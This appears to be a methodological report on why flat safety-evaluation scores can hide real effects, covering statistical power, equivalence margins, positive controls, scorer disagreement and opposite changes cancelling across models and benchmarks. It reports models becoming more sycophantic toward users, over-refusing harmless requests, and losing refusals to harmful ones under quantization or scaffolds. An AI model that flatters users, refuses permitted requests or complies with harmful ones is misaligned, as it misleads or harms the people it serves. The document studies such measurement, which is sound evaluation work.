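Flat scores are evidence of no effect only if the study would probably have detected a real effect. To do so, it needs enough prompts, prompts that can elicit the harm in question, a scorer that recognizes that harm, and a factor that actually varied. Having too few prompts usually produces a wide confidence interval, so readers can see the problem. The other failures can produce a narrow interval around zero, just as a factor with no effect would.

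### Power and the minimum detectable effect

The *power* of a study is the probability that it finds a significant result if the true effect has a particular size. The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true effect for which the power reaches a chosen level, usually 80%. For a two-sided test at the 5% level,

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE = 2.8 × SE

An observed difference has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant at the two-sided 5% level. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all studies would reach significance. If it were 0.84 standard errors larger, 80% would.

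Banterhearts gives minimum detectable effects of 6.5, 7.3 and 6.6 pp for its three models' overall safety scores, and warns that a real loss of 5 pp could go unnoticed. These figures come from the formula for two separate sets of prompts, but the design is paired. For Llama 3.2 1B, the unpaired standard error is 2.3 pp, and 2.8 times that is 6.5 pp. The paired standard errors for the three steps are about 0.46, 0.18 and 0.18 pp, which give minimum detectable effects of only 1.3, 0.5 and 0.5 pp.

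Those numbers are somewhat too optimistic, because the standard errors come from data in which almost no scores changed. A real loss of safety would change some scores and so make the standard errors larger. If the loss consisted of answers going from safe to unsafe, the minimum detectable effect for this model would be roughly 1.8 to 2.4 pp. An exact paired test gives a similar figure. When every change is in the same direction, the test needs at least six changed prompts for significance (five give a p-value of 0.06). The factor would have to change about 1.7% of the 468 prompts to have an 80% chance of changing six or more. The study was therefore large enough to detect an overall loss of 3 pp.

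The study was not large enough for every benchmark. Banterhearts puts the minimum detectable effect on AdvBench at 7.8 pp for Qwen and 19.7 pp for Llama 3.2 3B, and calls it ironic that the test is less sensitive for the less safe model. This difference is also a result of the unpaired formula, which gives the largest standard error when the refusal rate is near 50%. The precision of a paired test depends on how many outcomes change. By the six-change rule, the minimum detectable effect is about 8 pp for both models, which is still well above the 3 pp margin.

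TruthfulQA has 50 questions, so it is even less able to detect an effect. Banterhearts says its equivalence tests confirm that TruthfulQA scores were stable, but its published tests use the combined safety score. When Llama 3.2 3B went from one agent to two, its TruthfulQA score fell by 1.5 pp. If all the changed answers were on TruthfulQA, the 90% interval for this change runs from about −4.5 to +1.5 pp, so the equivalence test fails at a margin of 3 pp.

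### Power calculated from the result

Banterhearts also argues that its null result is credible because the observed effects are 70 times smaller than the minimum detectable effect. This is weak evidence. With an unpaired standard error of 2.3 pp, an observed change of +0.1 pp would have a 95% interval from −4.4 to +4.6 pp, so the data would still be consistent with a loss of 4 pp. The paired interval makes the result credible.

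Hoenig and Heisey (2001) criticize this kind of reasoning in general in *The Abuse of Power*. They found articles in 19 applied journals that recommended power calculations for interpreting non-significant results, and two of those journals asked authors for them. Researchers commonly treat the detectable effect as an upper limit on the true effect. In Hoenig and Heisey's counterexample, a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of about 1.03. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the result is just short of significance. If the true effect were 4, the study would have had a 97% chance of a significant result, so a researcher might conclude that the effect must be smaller than 4. But 4 is inside the confidence interval, so the data do not rule it out.

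Another practice is to report *observed power*, the power the study would have if the true effect were exactly the size observed. Some statistical software prints it automatically. Hoenig and Heisey show that this number depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. For the usual test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about 50%, and larger p-values give less.

Using observed power to support a null result also leads to absurd conclusions. In the concurrency study, Qwen's scores were identical with one agent and with two, which gives an observed power of 5%. For Llama 3.2 3B, the observed power is 13% for the step from one agent to two and 37% for four to eight. If high observed power supported the null, the strongest support would come from Llama's step from four agents to eight, where the fall in safety was closest to significant.

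Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) points out that the criticism of observed power does not apply to every power analysis done after data collection. It is reasonable to calculate the chance a finished study had of detecting a loss of 3 pp, if 3 pp was chosen for reasons unrelated to the result. This describes the design and helps in planning the next study, but readers still need the confidence interval to learn which effects the data rule out.

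### How many prompts an equivalence test needs

Planning an equivalence test requires a different calculation, because the aim is for the interval to fit inside the margin. In a paired design with yes/no outcomes, each prompt's difference is −1, 0 or +1. If the factor has no net effect, the variance of those differences equals the discordance rate d. The number of prompts needed for a margin m is then

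n = d × ((1.645 + z)/m)²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each one-sided test and z depends on the power. Singh uses this formula with z = 0.84, the usual value for 80% power, to get the 2,164 MMLU questions for a margin of 2 pp at 14% discordance.

That value of z is too small when the true difference is zero, because it leaves each one-sided test with a 20% chance of failing. The lower test fails when the estimate is too low by chance, and the upper test fails when it is too high. Both have to pass, so the chance of showing equivalence is only 100% − 20% − 20% = 60%. For 80% power, each test can fail only 10% of the time, which requires z = 1.28 and 2,998 questions. Singh correctly explains in the appendix why the 5% level should be one-sided, but does not make the matching adjustment for power. Singh's other MMLU figures need the same correction, from 962 to 1,333 questions for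 a margin of 3 pp and from 8,656 to 11,990 for 1 pp.

The error does not change the result of Singh's audit of published claims. With either formula, only one of the 11 claims with enough information to assess used too few questions at 2 pp. That claim, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions. Singh's formula requires 2,010, and the corrected one requires 2,784.

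Singh's figure of 2,164 questions is right for a non-inferiority test, which has only one limit. The smaller z is also right for an equivalence test when the true difference is well away from zero, because only the nearer limit is then likely to make the test fail. But in that case the formula must use the distance from the true difference to the nearer limit instead of the margin. If compression lowered accuracy by 1 pp, a test with a margin of 2 pp would need 8,656 questions.

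The table gives the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing if the factor has no net effect. The last row is for a design that uses separate prompts in each condition.

| Design | ±3 pp | ±2 pp | ±1 pp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompts, 5% of outcomes change | 476 | 1,071 | 4,282 |
| Same prompts, 14% change | 1,333 | 2,998 | 11,990 |
| Same prompts, 25% change | 2,379 | 5,353 | 21,410 |
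| Separate prompts, 90% refusal rate | 1,713 per condition | 3,854 | 15,415 |

In every row, the number of prompts quadruples when the margin is halved and doubles when the discordance rate doubles. When a quarter of outcomes change, a paired design needs more prompts per condition than the unpaired example at 90% refusal. The comparison is unfair to pairing, because a model that refuses 90% of prompts at both levels can have a discordance rate of at most 20%. A rate of 25% requires scores closer to 50%, where an unpaired design would need more prompts too.

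A benchmark's difficulty does not reliably predict its discordance rate. Singh found a typical rate of 4.8% on GPQA. GPQA is much harder than MMLU but needs only about a third as many questions. Evaluators can run a small pilot on their own models and plan for a rate somewhat higher than the one they find.

Banterhearts' equivalence test passed easily because very few answers changed. Its 468 prompts would have been far too few if concurrency had changed as many outcomes as compression does on MMLU. At a discordance rate of 14%, a test with a 3 pp margin would have passed only about 7% of the time, even with no net effect.

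### Positive controls

A large sample does not help if the test cannot detect the harm. The International Council for Harmonisation's E10 guideline on control groups in clinical trials uses the term *assay sensitivity* for a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from an ineffective one. It warns that this ability cannot be taken for granted, since trials of effective antidepressants often fail to show a difference from placebo. Carelessness is also a bigger danger when a company wants to show that two treatments are equivalent, because skipped pills and badly recorded outcomes make the two groups' results more alike.

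One remedy is a *positive control*, a condition already known to have an effect. If the study detects that effect, it could probably have detected a similar one from the factor being tested. Studies of the heart's QT interval under ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) commonly include a group that takes moxifloxacin as a positive control. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a trade magazine, this group is meant to show that the trial can detect a change just large enough to concern regulators, typically about 5 milliseconds. In the baxdrostat study, the lower end of the confidence interval for moxifloxacin's effect was 8.8 milliseconds, so that study clearly could detect such a change.

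Regulators later let companies omit the positive control if they had tested the new drug at a high enough multiple of patients' expected exposure. An operator who plans to run eight agents could do the equivalent by testing many more than eight.

### Quantization as a known harm

The concurrency study had no positive control of its own. The closest substitute is the project's work on quantization, which used the same safety prompts and keyword scorer. Banterhearts contrasts a change of about 0.1 pp from concurrency with a loss of up to 57 pp from quantization. The 57 pp figure is the drop in Llama 3.2 1B's refusal rate under Q2_K, a format that stores each number in about 2.5 bits.

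The drop nearly disappears when a language model judges refusals instead of the keyword scorer. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026) gives refusal rates from both scorers. The table compares unquantized models with versions quantized using Q2_K and GPTQ, which uses about 4 bits.

| Model and format | Refusals by keyword | Refusals by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, Q2_K | 93.6% to 36.8% | 100% to 97.7% |
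| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 93.6% to 25.5% | 100% to 55.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Q2_K | 84.1% to 34.1% | 91.8% to 82.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, GPTQ | 84.1% to 36.4% | 91.8% to 62.3% |

GPTQ is a much better positive control than Q2_K, because both scorers show a large loss. The judge's figures for Llama still need caution. The counts of judged answers suggest that a Qwen model judged the unquantized Llama and Google's Gemma 3 12B judged the GPTQ version, so part of the 44-point drop could come from the change of judge. Gemma seems to have judged both versions of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, and the loss there was still 29.5 points. Banterhearts also had Claude Sonnet 4 relabel 11,470 answers, and its labels matched Gemma's on 89.9% of them.

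*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* provides independent evidence that quantization can remove refusals. It tested 11 models on 1,894 prompts with a compressed KV cache. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%. The precision at which refusals collapsed varied widely between model families, so evaluators would have to confirm that their control reduces refusals in the model they are testing.

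But detecting a loss of 30 or 60 points doesn't show that a study could detect a loss of 3. A smaller step would be more convincing. The concurrency study ran Llama 3.2 1B in Q4_K_M, a format of nearly 5 bits. In the quantization study, going from that format to the 3.5-bit Q3_K_S lowered the refusal rate from 90.5% to 80.0% by keyword and from 99.5% to 96.4% by judge. The 3.1-point drop by judge almost exactly equals the margin, and both formats run on Ollama.

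The control should also be part of the same study. Banterhearts compared the single-agent scores of the two Llama models with those from its quantization study, which used the same models in the same format a day or two earlier. Nine of the 12 scores agreed within 5 pp, but Llama 3.2 3B refused 54% of AdvBench requests in one study and 47% in the other. Banterhearts suggests prompt order, Ollama's internal state or a different version of Ollama as possible causes, and calls the direction of the difference reassuring. The size of the difference matters more, because it is over twice the equivalence margin. Something about the set-up changed the refusal rate by more than changing the number of agents did, so a control run at another time may not show what this study could detect.

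### Whether the factor was really applied

An evaluation can also find no effect because the factor did not vary as intended. Psychologists call a test for this a *manipulation check*. Waiting time serves as this check in the concurrency study. It rose with every added agent, which shows that the extra agents did put more load on the system.

The waiting times show less clearly how Ollama handled that load. Suppose that each agent sent its next prompt as soon as it had an answer, that Ollama processed strictly one request at a time, and that the whole single-agent wait was processing time. Eight agents would then wait eight times as long, which for Llama 3.2 1B is about 2,480 milliseconds, but Banterhearts measured 972. The agents may have paused between prompts, or much of the single-agent wait may have been overhead that did not hold up the queue. Ollama may also have processed some requests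 together, which would undermine the explanation for why concurrency should be harmless. A log of how many requests were running at each moment would settle this.

Kadadekar had a more serious problem when testing whether the other prompts in a batch affect safety, because he could confirm only 22.1% of the intended batches. This biases the result towards no effect. If none of the unconfirmed prompts had shared a batch, a 5 pp effect on the prompts that did would appear as 1.1 pp in the average. The test could reliably detect an average effect of 4.7 pp, which would then require an effect of about 21 pp on the batched prompts. This is the worst case, since many of the unconfirmed batches may have run as intended.

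A manipulation check can also show that a factor changed more than the researchers intended. Gringras examined what the map-reduce scaffold passed on when it split up a task. The answer options of multiple-choice questions appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in at most five inputs at any later position. The models doing the work were therefore mostly answering open-ended questions. This could account for much of the scaffold's 7.3 pp loss, since changing the question format alone moved scores by about 5 to 20 pp on most of the benchmarks tested.

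### Scoring errors shrink effects

Mistakes by the scorer make real effects look smaller. Let *sensitivity* be the share of unsafe answers that the scorer labels unsafe, and *specificity* the share of safe answers that it labels safe. If both are the same at every level of the factor,

observed change = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true change

Suppose a scorer has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, and adding agents raises the true rate of unsafe answers from 10% to 15%. With one agent, the scorer flags 90% of the unsafe answers and 30% of the safe ones, or 36% of all answers. With more agents, it flags 39%, so the measured safety rate falls by 3 percentage points when the true rate falls by 5.

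This makes a real effect harder to find in an ordinary significance test and a false claim of "no effect that matters" more likely in an equivalence test. With this scorer, a study that rules out an observed loss of 3 pp has ruled out only a true loss of 5 pp. To rule out a true loss of 3 pp, it needs a margin of 1.8 pp on the observed scores, which takes about 2.8 times as many prompts at the same discordance rate. At the extreme, a scorer that labelled every answer a refusal would produce identical scores at every level of the factor, however much harm the factor did.

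Researchers can correct for this if they know the error rates. Dividing an observed interval from −2 to +1 pp by 0.6 gives a corrected interval from −3.3 to +1.7 pp. To estimate the error rates, they need people to label a sample of the answers. Uncertainty about those rates widens the corrected interval further.

Scoring errors can be much larger than in this example. Singh scored the same 1,000 answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, with two rules that come with a widely used evaluation program. Accuracy was 23.2% under the strict rule and 56.6% under the flexible one, partly because the strict rule rejected answers written with a dollar sign. If the flexible rule is right, the strict one counts only about 41% of correct answers as correct, and a true fall of 5 percentage points would appear as a measured fall of about 2.

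The formula fails if the factor changes the scorer's error rates. A keyword scorer may recognize "I cannot" but miss "I can't", so a factor that only changes how the model words its refusals would look like a loss of safety. This probably explains much of the disagreement over Q2_K. Gringras reports that replacing the study's language-model judge with a keyword classifier would have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings.

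### Two scorers with a kappa of 0.067

The concurrency study used the keyword scorer for its main results and had a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, judge the same answers. On the refusal prompts the two scorers agreed 82.7% of the time, with a *Cohen's kappa* of 0.067. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

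A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here both scorers labelled most answers as refusals, so they would have agreed 81.5% of the time by chance.

With one agent, the three models gave 660 answers to refusal prompts, and the keyword scorer labelled 119 of them as compliance. Given the reported agreement and kappa, the judge must have labelled about five answers as compliance, all of them among the 119. The scorers therefore disagreed about roughly 114 answers, all of which only the keyword scorer labelled as compliance. The reported kappa of 0.067 is the highest possible when one scorer labels 119 answers as compliance and the other labels five.

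The low kappa means that at least one scorer is badly wrong about how often these models comply, but it doesn't mean that the labels are random. Both scorers are probably partly wrong. The keyword scorer misses refusals with contractions such as "I can't", as Banterhearts acknowledges in its quantization report. The judge found hardly any compliance, even though more than half of the prompts were attempts to get round the models' safeguards or direct versions of those requests. The judge is also from the same family as one of the three models.

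If the judge is right, the keyword scorer wrongly counts at least 41 of Llama 3.2 3B's 100 AdvBench answers as compliance. Those prompts already count as failures, so the score would not fall if the model began to comply with them. A true loss of 5 percentage points, spread evenly over the prompts, would lower the measured score by less than 3. If the keyword scorer is right, the judge misses almost all harmful answers and is useless as a check.

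Agreement and kappa were the same with one, two, four and eight agents. Banterhearts takes this as further support for its null result. It suggests that concurrency did not change how the scorers disagree, but two scorers that label nearly identical answers will disagree in the same way every time, even if both are wrong. Comparing the answers themselves would be a stronger check. If a model's answer to a prompt is word for word the same with one agent and with eight, no scorer could find a difference in safety. A person could read each pair that differs, and in this study there may be few enough to read them all.

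## Averages near zero that hide opposite changes

An equivalence test rules out a large change only in the quantity tested, which is usually an average. If a factor raises the refusal rate by 10 percentage points on half the prompts and lowers it by 10 points on the other half, the average change is zero, and a large enough study will show equivalence at any margin. Changes can also cancel across benchmarks or models. An operator usually runs one model on its own mix of requests, so the average may be a poor guide to the effect in that deployment.

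### Two scaffolds that pass on average

Gringras tested the February 2026 versions of six models: DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model answered up to 2,617 test cases both directly and through the ReAct, multi-agent and map-reduce scaffolds. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. The cases came from BBQ, TruthfulQA, a set of sycophancy questions, and a combination of XSTest and OR-Bench, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests but answers harmless ones that sound unsafe.

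The preregistered margin was 2 pp, which Gringras considers the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. Gringras later changed the plan, adding Mistral and using an addendum to replace the original sycophancy questions, which turned out to test factual knowledge.

ReAct and multi-agent each lowered the pooled safety score by 0.8 pp. The 90% intervals run from −1.19 to −0.30 pp for ReAct and from −1.37 to −0.28 pp for multi-agent, so both scaffolds are equivalent to direct calls on average. The results vary much more by benchmark. The table gives the change for each benchmark in percentage points, with 90% intervals.

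| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 (−0.7 to +0.3), equivalent | −7.6 (−8.6 to −6.5) | −8.3 (−9.2 to −7.5) |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 (−1.1 to +1.7), equivalent | +2.1 (+0.9 to +3.3) | +0.2 (−1.5 to +2.1) |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 (−0.1 to +1.3), equivalent | +4.1 (+3.2 to +5.1) | −19.4 (−20.5 to −18.1) |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 (−6.4 to −4.1) | −0.5 (−1.2 to +0.3), equivalent | +6.7 (+5.0 to +8.4) |

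Only four of the 12 comparisons pass. The multi-agent scaffold passes on average because its gains on TruthfulQA and sycophancy offset most of its loss on BBQ. Without TruthfulQA, its average loss would have been about 3.2 pp, well outside the margin, so the pooled result depends heavily on which benchmarks were included.

The change in the BBQ score is itself an average of two opposite changes. On ambiguous questions, where the passage doesn't give enough information and the right answer is "unknown", the multi-agent scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions with a clear answer, it lowered accuracy from 84.9% to 67.9%. The scaffold's critic looks for bias, among other things, and may have made the models answer "unknown" too often. In a separate experiment, strong instructions to check for bias raised the rate of "unknown" answers to questions with a clear answer from 9.4%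 to 31.6%.

A higher score can also hide a loss of safety. Map-reduce improved the XSTest/OR-Bench score, and GPT-5.2's refusal rate on the harmless requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. But Llama 4's refusal rate on the unsafe requests also fell, from 94.4% to 83.2%, so the share it did not refuse tripled.

### Opposite changes on the same questions

The models differed most on the sycophancy questions under map-reduce. This table shows how often each model resisted agreeing with the user. It leaves out Gemini because a different version of that model answered these questions.

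| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 pp |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 pp |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 pp |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 pp |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 pp |

The average change is close to zero, and its 90% interval only just crosses the 2 pp margin. It would pass the equivalence test with a margin of 3 pp, which Gringras used as a sensitivity check. Yet Opus would lose a third of its resistance to sycophancy if an operator put it into this scaffold. Of the 2,473 pairs of answers, 336 changed from sycophantic to non-sycophantic and 330 changed the other way.

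Gringras suggests a possible reason. In map-reduce, the model breaks each question into sub-questions, which sometimes repeat the user's politics, values or opinions. When they did, the final answer was sycophantic 74.6% of the time, compared with 60.3% otherwise. Opus repeated such details in half of its cases and Llama 4 in a quarter. The analysis was exploratory, and the association may not be causal.

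Each model's overall score would also have hidden the opposite changes. Llama 4's rose by only 0.9 pp under map-reduce because it lost about 3.3 pp on the other three benchmarks combined.

### Changes that depend on the scorer

An earlier version of the study scored XSTest and OR-Bench with a keyword classifier, and Gringras later replaced it with the preregistered method, a language-model judge. The two agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.35 over 11,622 answers. One of the five exploratory findings, a drop in over-refusal under map-reduce, was about the same with either scorer (15.3 and 13.7 pp). The others changed:

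- DeepSeek had seemed to soften by 14.2 pp on borderline requests, but the judge found a change of 3.6 pp in the opposite direction.
- A 28.6 pp fall in exact three-way agreement became no change.
- The share of intermediate calls that leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- An apparent division of models into three types of safety behaviour held up only on clear-cut requests.

How unreadable answers are scored can reverse the sign of a small effect. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 1.0% of Gemini's direct responses and 3.4% of its ReAct responses. ReAct lowered Gemini's score by 1.6 percentage points if these responses are counted as unsafe, but raised it by 0.6 points if they are excluded.

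### Churn on single questions

Singh looked for the same cancellation at the level of single questions, using public records of compressed models and their originals. The records measure accuracy instead of safety, but opposite changes can cancel in the same way. Singh made 1,707 comparisons, each covering one pair of models on one task, with models from 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. The median discordance rate, which Singh calls *churn*, was 12.0%, while the median net change in accuracy was only 2.2 percentage points.

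In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model and the original had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. The most extreme case was an MMLU subject with 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. A developer could truthfully report no change in accuracy there, although about a third of the outcomes had changed.

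The ratio of churn to net change was about 5.2 for both community-made compressed models from 2023 and one vendor's newer ones. This ratio depends on the number of questions. If churn is 12% and answers are equally likely to change in either direction, the typical net change would be about 2.3 pp with 100 questions, making churn five times as large. With 1,000 questions, it would be 0.7 pp, making churn 16 times as large. Many of the comparisons used few questions, so a ratio of five is roughly what balanced changes would produce.

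### Two compression methods and five calibration samples

Singh also ran a preregistered experiment on two popular compression methods, GPTQ and AWQ. Both store each of a model's weights in about 4 bits and use a small sample of text, the calibration sample, to choose how to do this with the least damage. The experiment covered eight cases, pairing each of four models with each of two benchmarks, MMLU and GSM8K. In each case, Singh used five different calibration samples and compressed the model once with each method on each sample.

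In five of the eight cases, GPTQ was ahead with at least one calibration sample and AWQ was ahead with another. The median ratio of churn to net change was 12.7. For Qwen 2.5 7B on GSM8K, the two methods averaged 74.3% and 73.7% accuracy, but 17.7% of the outcomes differed between them.

If two methods were equally good, five independent calibration samples would all favour the same one only 6% of the time, so nearly every case would show a reversal. The reversals therefore mean that the difference between the methods is often small compared with the effect of the calibration sample. On GSM8K, which had only 1,000 questions, sampling noise could explain much of the variation. The MMLU results are stronger evidence because that test has 14,042 questions. GPTQ's accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B varied by 4.0 pp between calibration samples, while the average gap between the methods was 1.7 pp.

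Averaging over the five samples made the ranking much more stable. But an operator deploys one compressed model, made with one calibration sample, so showing that two methods are equivalent on average does not show that two particular compressed models are.

### An FP8 cache and over-refusal

The comparison of FP8 and 16-bit caches, which found no changes in 8,976 pairs of answers to harmful prompts, also included XSTest. Kadadekar, in *Measurement-Validity Substrate and the Inference-Flag Safety Null Line*, reports that 133 of roughly 11,800 XSTest pairs changed. FP8 made 87 outcomes worse and 46 better, a net loss of about 0.35 pp. The published odds ratios imply these counts for each model family:

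| Family | Worse with FP8 | Better with FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 (two models) | 79 | 20 |
| Llama 3.2 (two models) | 7 | 15 |
| Phi-3 (one model) | 1 | 11 |

The small average loss comes entirely from Qwen, and the other two families changed in the opposite direction. Kadadekar interprets the Qwen result as a rise in over-refusal, meaning the models refused more harmless requests that sound alarming. XSTest also contains unsafe requests, so confirming this requires separate counts for harmless and unsafe requests.

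Kadadekar puts the rise at under one percentage point, but Qwen's net loss was 59 outcomes out of at most 5,400 pairs, or at least 1.1 percentage points. The 99 changed outcomes are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the study ran the same prompts in six settings and one unstable prompt could account for several changes. The effect is still small, and an operator using Qwen could reasonably monitor over-refusal instead of avoiding FP8.

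### Equivalence for each model and benchmark

The most direct remedy is to test every model on every benchmark separately, but this takes far more data than testing the average. At a discordance rate of 10%, a comparison on 500 prompts has a 90% interval of about ±2.3 pp, so it would fail an equivalence test with a 2 pp margin even if the net change were zero. The scaffolding study's 60,112 answers are therefore too few to establish equivalence for many of its model-benchmark pairs. Evaluators can add prompts, or choose a wider margin for subgroups in advance and report it.

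As with the nine concurrency tests, whether a correction is needed depends on the claim. A claim that ReAct is equivalent to direct calls on all four benchmarks would not need one, but that claim fails because of XSTest/OR-Bench.

Presenting each of the four passes among the 12 comparisons as a separate finding requires a correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction would widen the intervals from 1.645 to 2.64 standard errors either side of the estimate. Judging by the published intervals, three of the four would still pass. ReAct on sycophancy would fail because its interval would run from about −2.0 to +2.5 pp.

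Researchers can also test for an *interaction*, meaning that the factor's effect differs between groups. Gringras found very strong evidence that the scaffolds affect models differently (p < 10⁻⁹⁴). A non-significant result would not have shown that the scaffolds affect all models alike.

### Letting the effect vary between models

A *varying-slope model* estimates the average effect and how much the effect differs between groups. For a factor with several levels, each group gets its own slope:

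slope in group j = β + uⱼ

Here β is the average slope, and the deviations uⱼ are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ. An equivalence test on β covers only the average. If τ is large, many groups' slopes can be outside the margin even when β is well inside it.

For example, the multi-agent scaffold changed the six models' overall scores by +3.8, +0.6, −0.2, −1.3, −3.9 and −3.9 pp. With only two conditions, each model's slope is the change in its score. The average is −0.8 pp and the standard deviation is 2.9 pp, most of which is probably real variation between models. If other models varied in the same way, about a third would lose more than 2 pp and about a sixth would gain more than 2 pp.

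The study's intervals for the pooled result come from resampling the test cases while keeping the same six models. Treating the models as a sample from a larger population instead gives a 90% interval from −3.2 to +1.6 pp for multi-agent and from −2.4 to +0.9 pp for ReAct. Neither scaffold then passes the equivalence test with a 2 pp margin, so the study supports equivalence for the average of these six models but not for models in general.

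Six groups are too few to estimate τ well, so its 95% interval here is wide, from about 1.8 to 7.2 pp. Varying-slope models also pull each group's estimate towards the average, especially when the group has few prompts. This usually makes the estimates more accurate, but it can make a small group with a serious problem look normal.

### Bounding the worst subgroup

An operator may only need to know how bad the worst case could be. Researchers can calculate a one-sided 95% lower limit for the change in each subgroup and report the lowest. They don't need to correct for the number of subgroups, because the limit for the truly worst subgroup has at most a 5% chance of being too high, and the lowest limit can't be higher than that one.

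For the multi-agent scaffold, the lowest limit is −8.6 pp, on BBQ, so we can say with 95% confidence that no benchmark's average fell by more than that. For ReAct, the lowest limit is −6.4 pp, on XSTest/OR-Bench. The method gives a very loose bound when there are many small subgroups. If 24 equally noisy subgroups all had no true effect, the lowest limit would typically be about 3.6 standard errors below zero.

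A rougher bound covers subgroups that nobody thought to define. If 2% of all prompts went from safe to unsafe, the safety rate in a subgroup containing a fifth of the prompts can have fallen by at most 10 pp, which would happen if all the newly unsafe prompts belonged to it. To apply this bound to prompts outside the study, researchers should replace the 2% with its upper confidence limit. The bound can't be calculated from the net change alone, because it depends on how many prompts went from safe to unsafe.

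### Whether churn is harmless

Much churn may be random variation unrelated to the factor. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will give different outcomes in 18% of pairs of runs, even if nothing has changed. Changing the evaluation settings can also cause churn. When Singh changed them for one uncompressed Qwen model, between 0.84 and 1.59 times as many outcomes changed as when a compressed version replaced it. Churn also occurs outside safety tests. In the scaffolding study, map-reduce changed 30.9% of the outcomes on a control set of factual questions about AI, but the net change was only −0.8 pp.

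Evaluators can measure this run-to-run variation by running the baseline condition twice. If two single-agent runs differ on 5% of prompts, and a single-agent run and an eight-agent run also differ on 5%, there is little reason to attribute the differences to the extra agents. If the single-agent and eight-agent runs differ on 12% instead, the extra agents are probably changing individual outcomes, even when the average score stays the same.

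Random variation can't explain the opposite changes in sycophancy. Each model answered 500 questions, so random changes in individual answers would mostly cancel out. The standard error of each model's change is at most about 4 pp, however many answers changed. Opus's loss of 16.8 pp and Llama 4's gain of 18.8 pp are both more than four times that.

Churn can also matter when the changes balance exactly. Newly refusing a request about picking locks does not make up for newly answering one about nerve agents. Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests under each of two conditions, with 4% of requests succeeding only under the first and another 4% only under the second. The averages are equal, but an attacker who can try both conditions will succeed on 14% of the requests.
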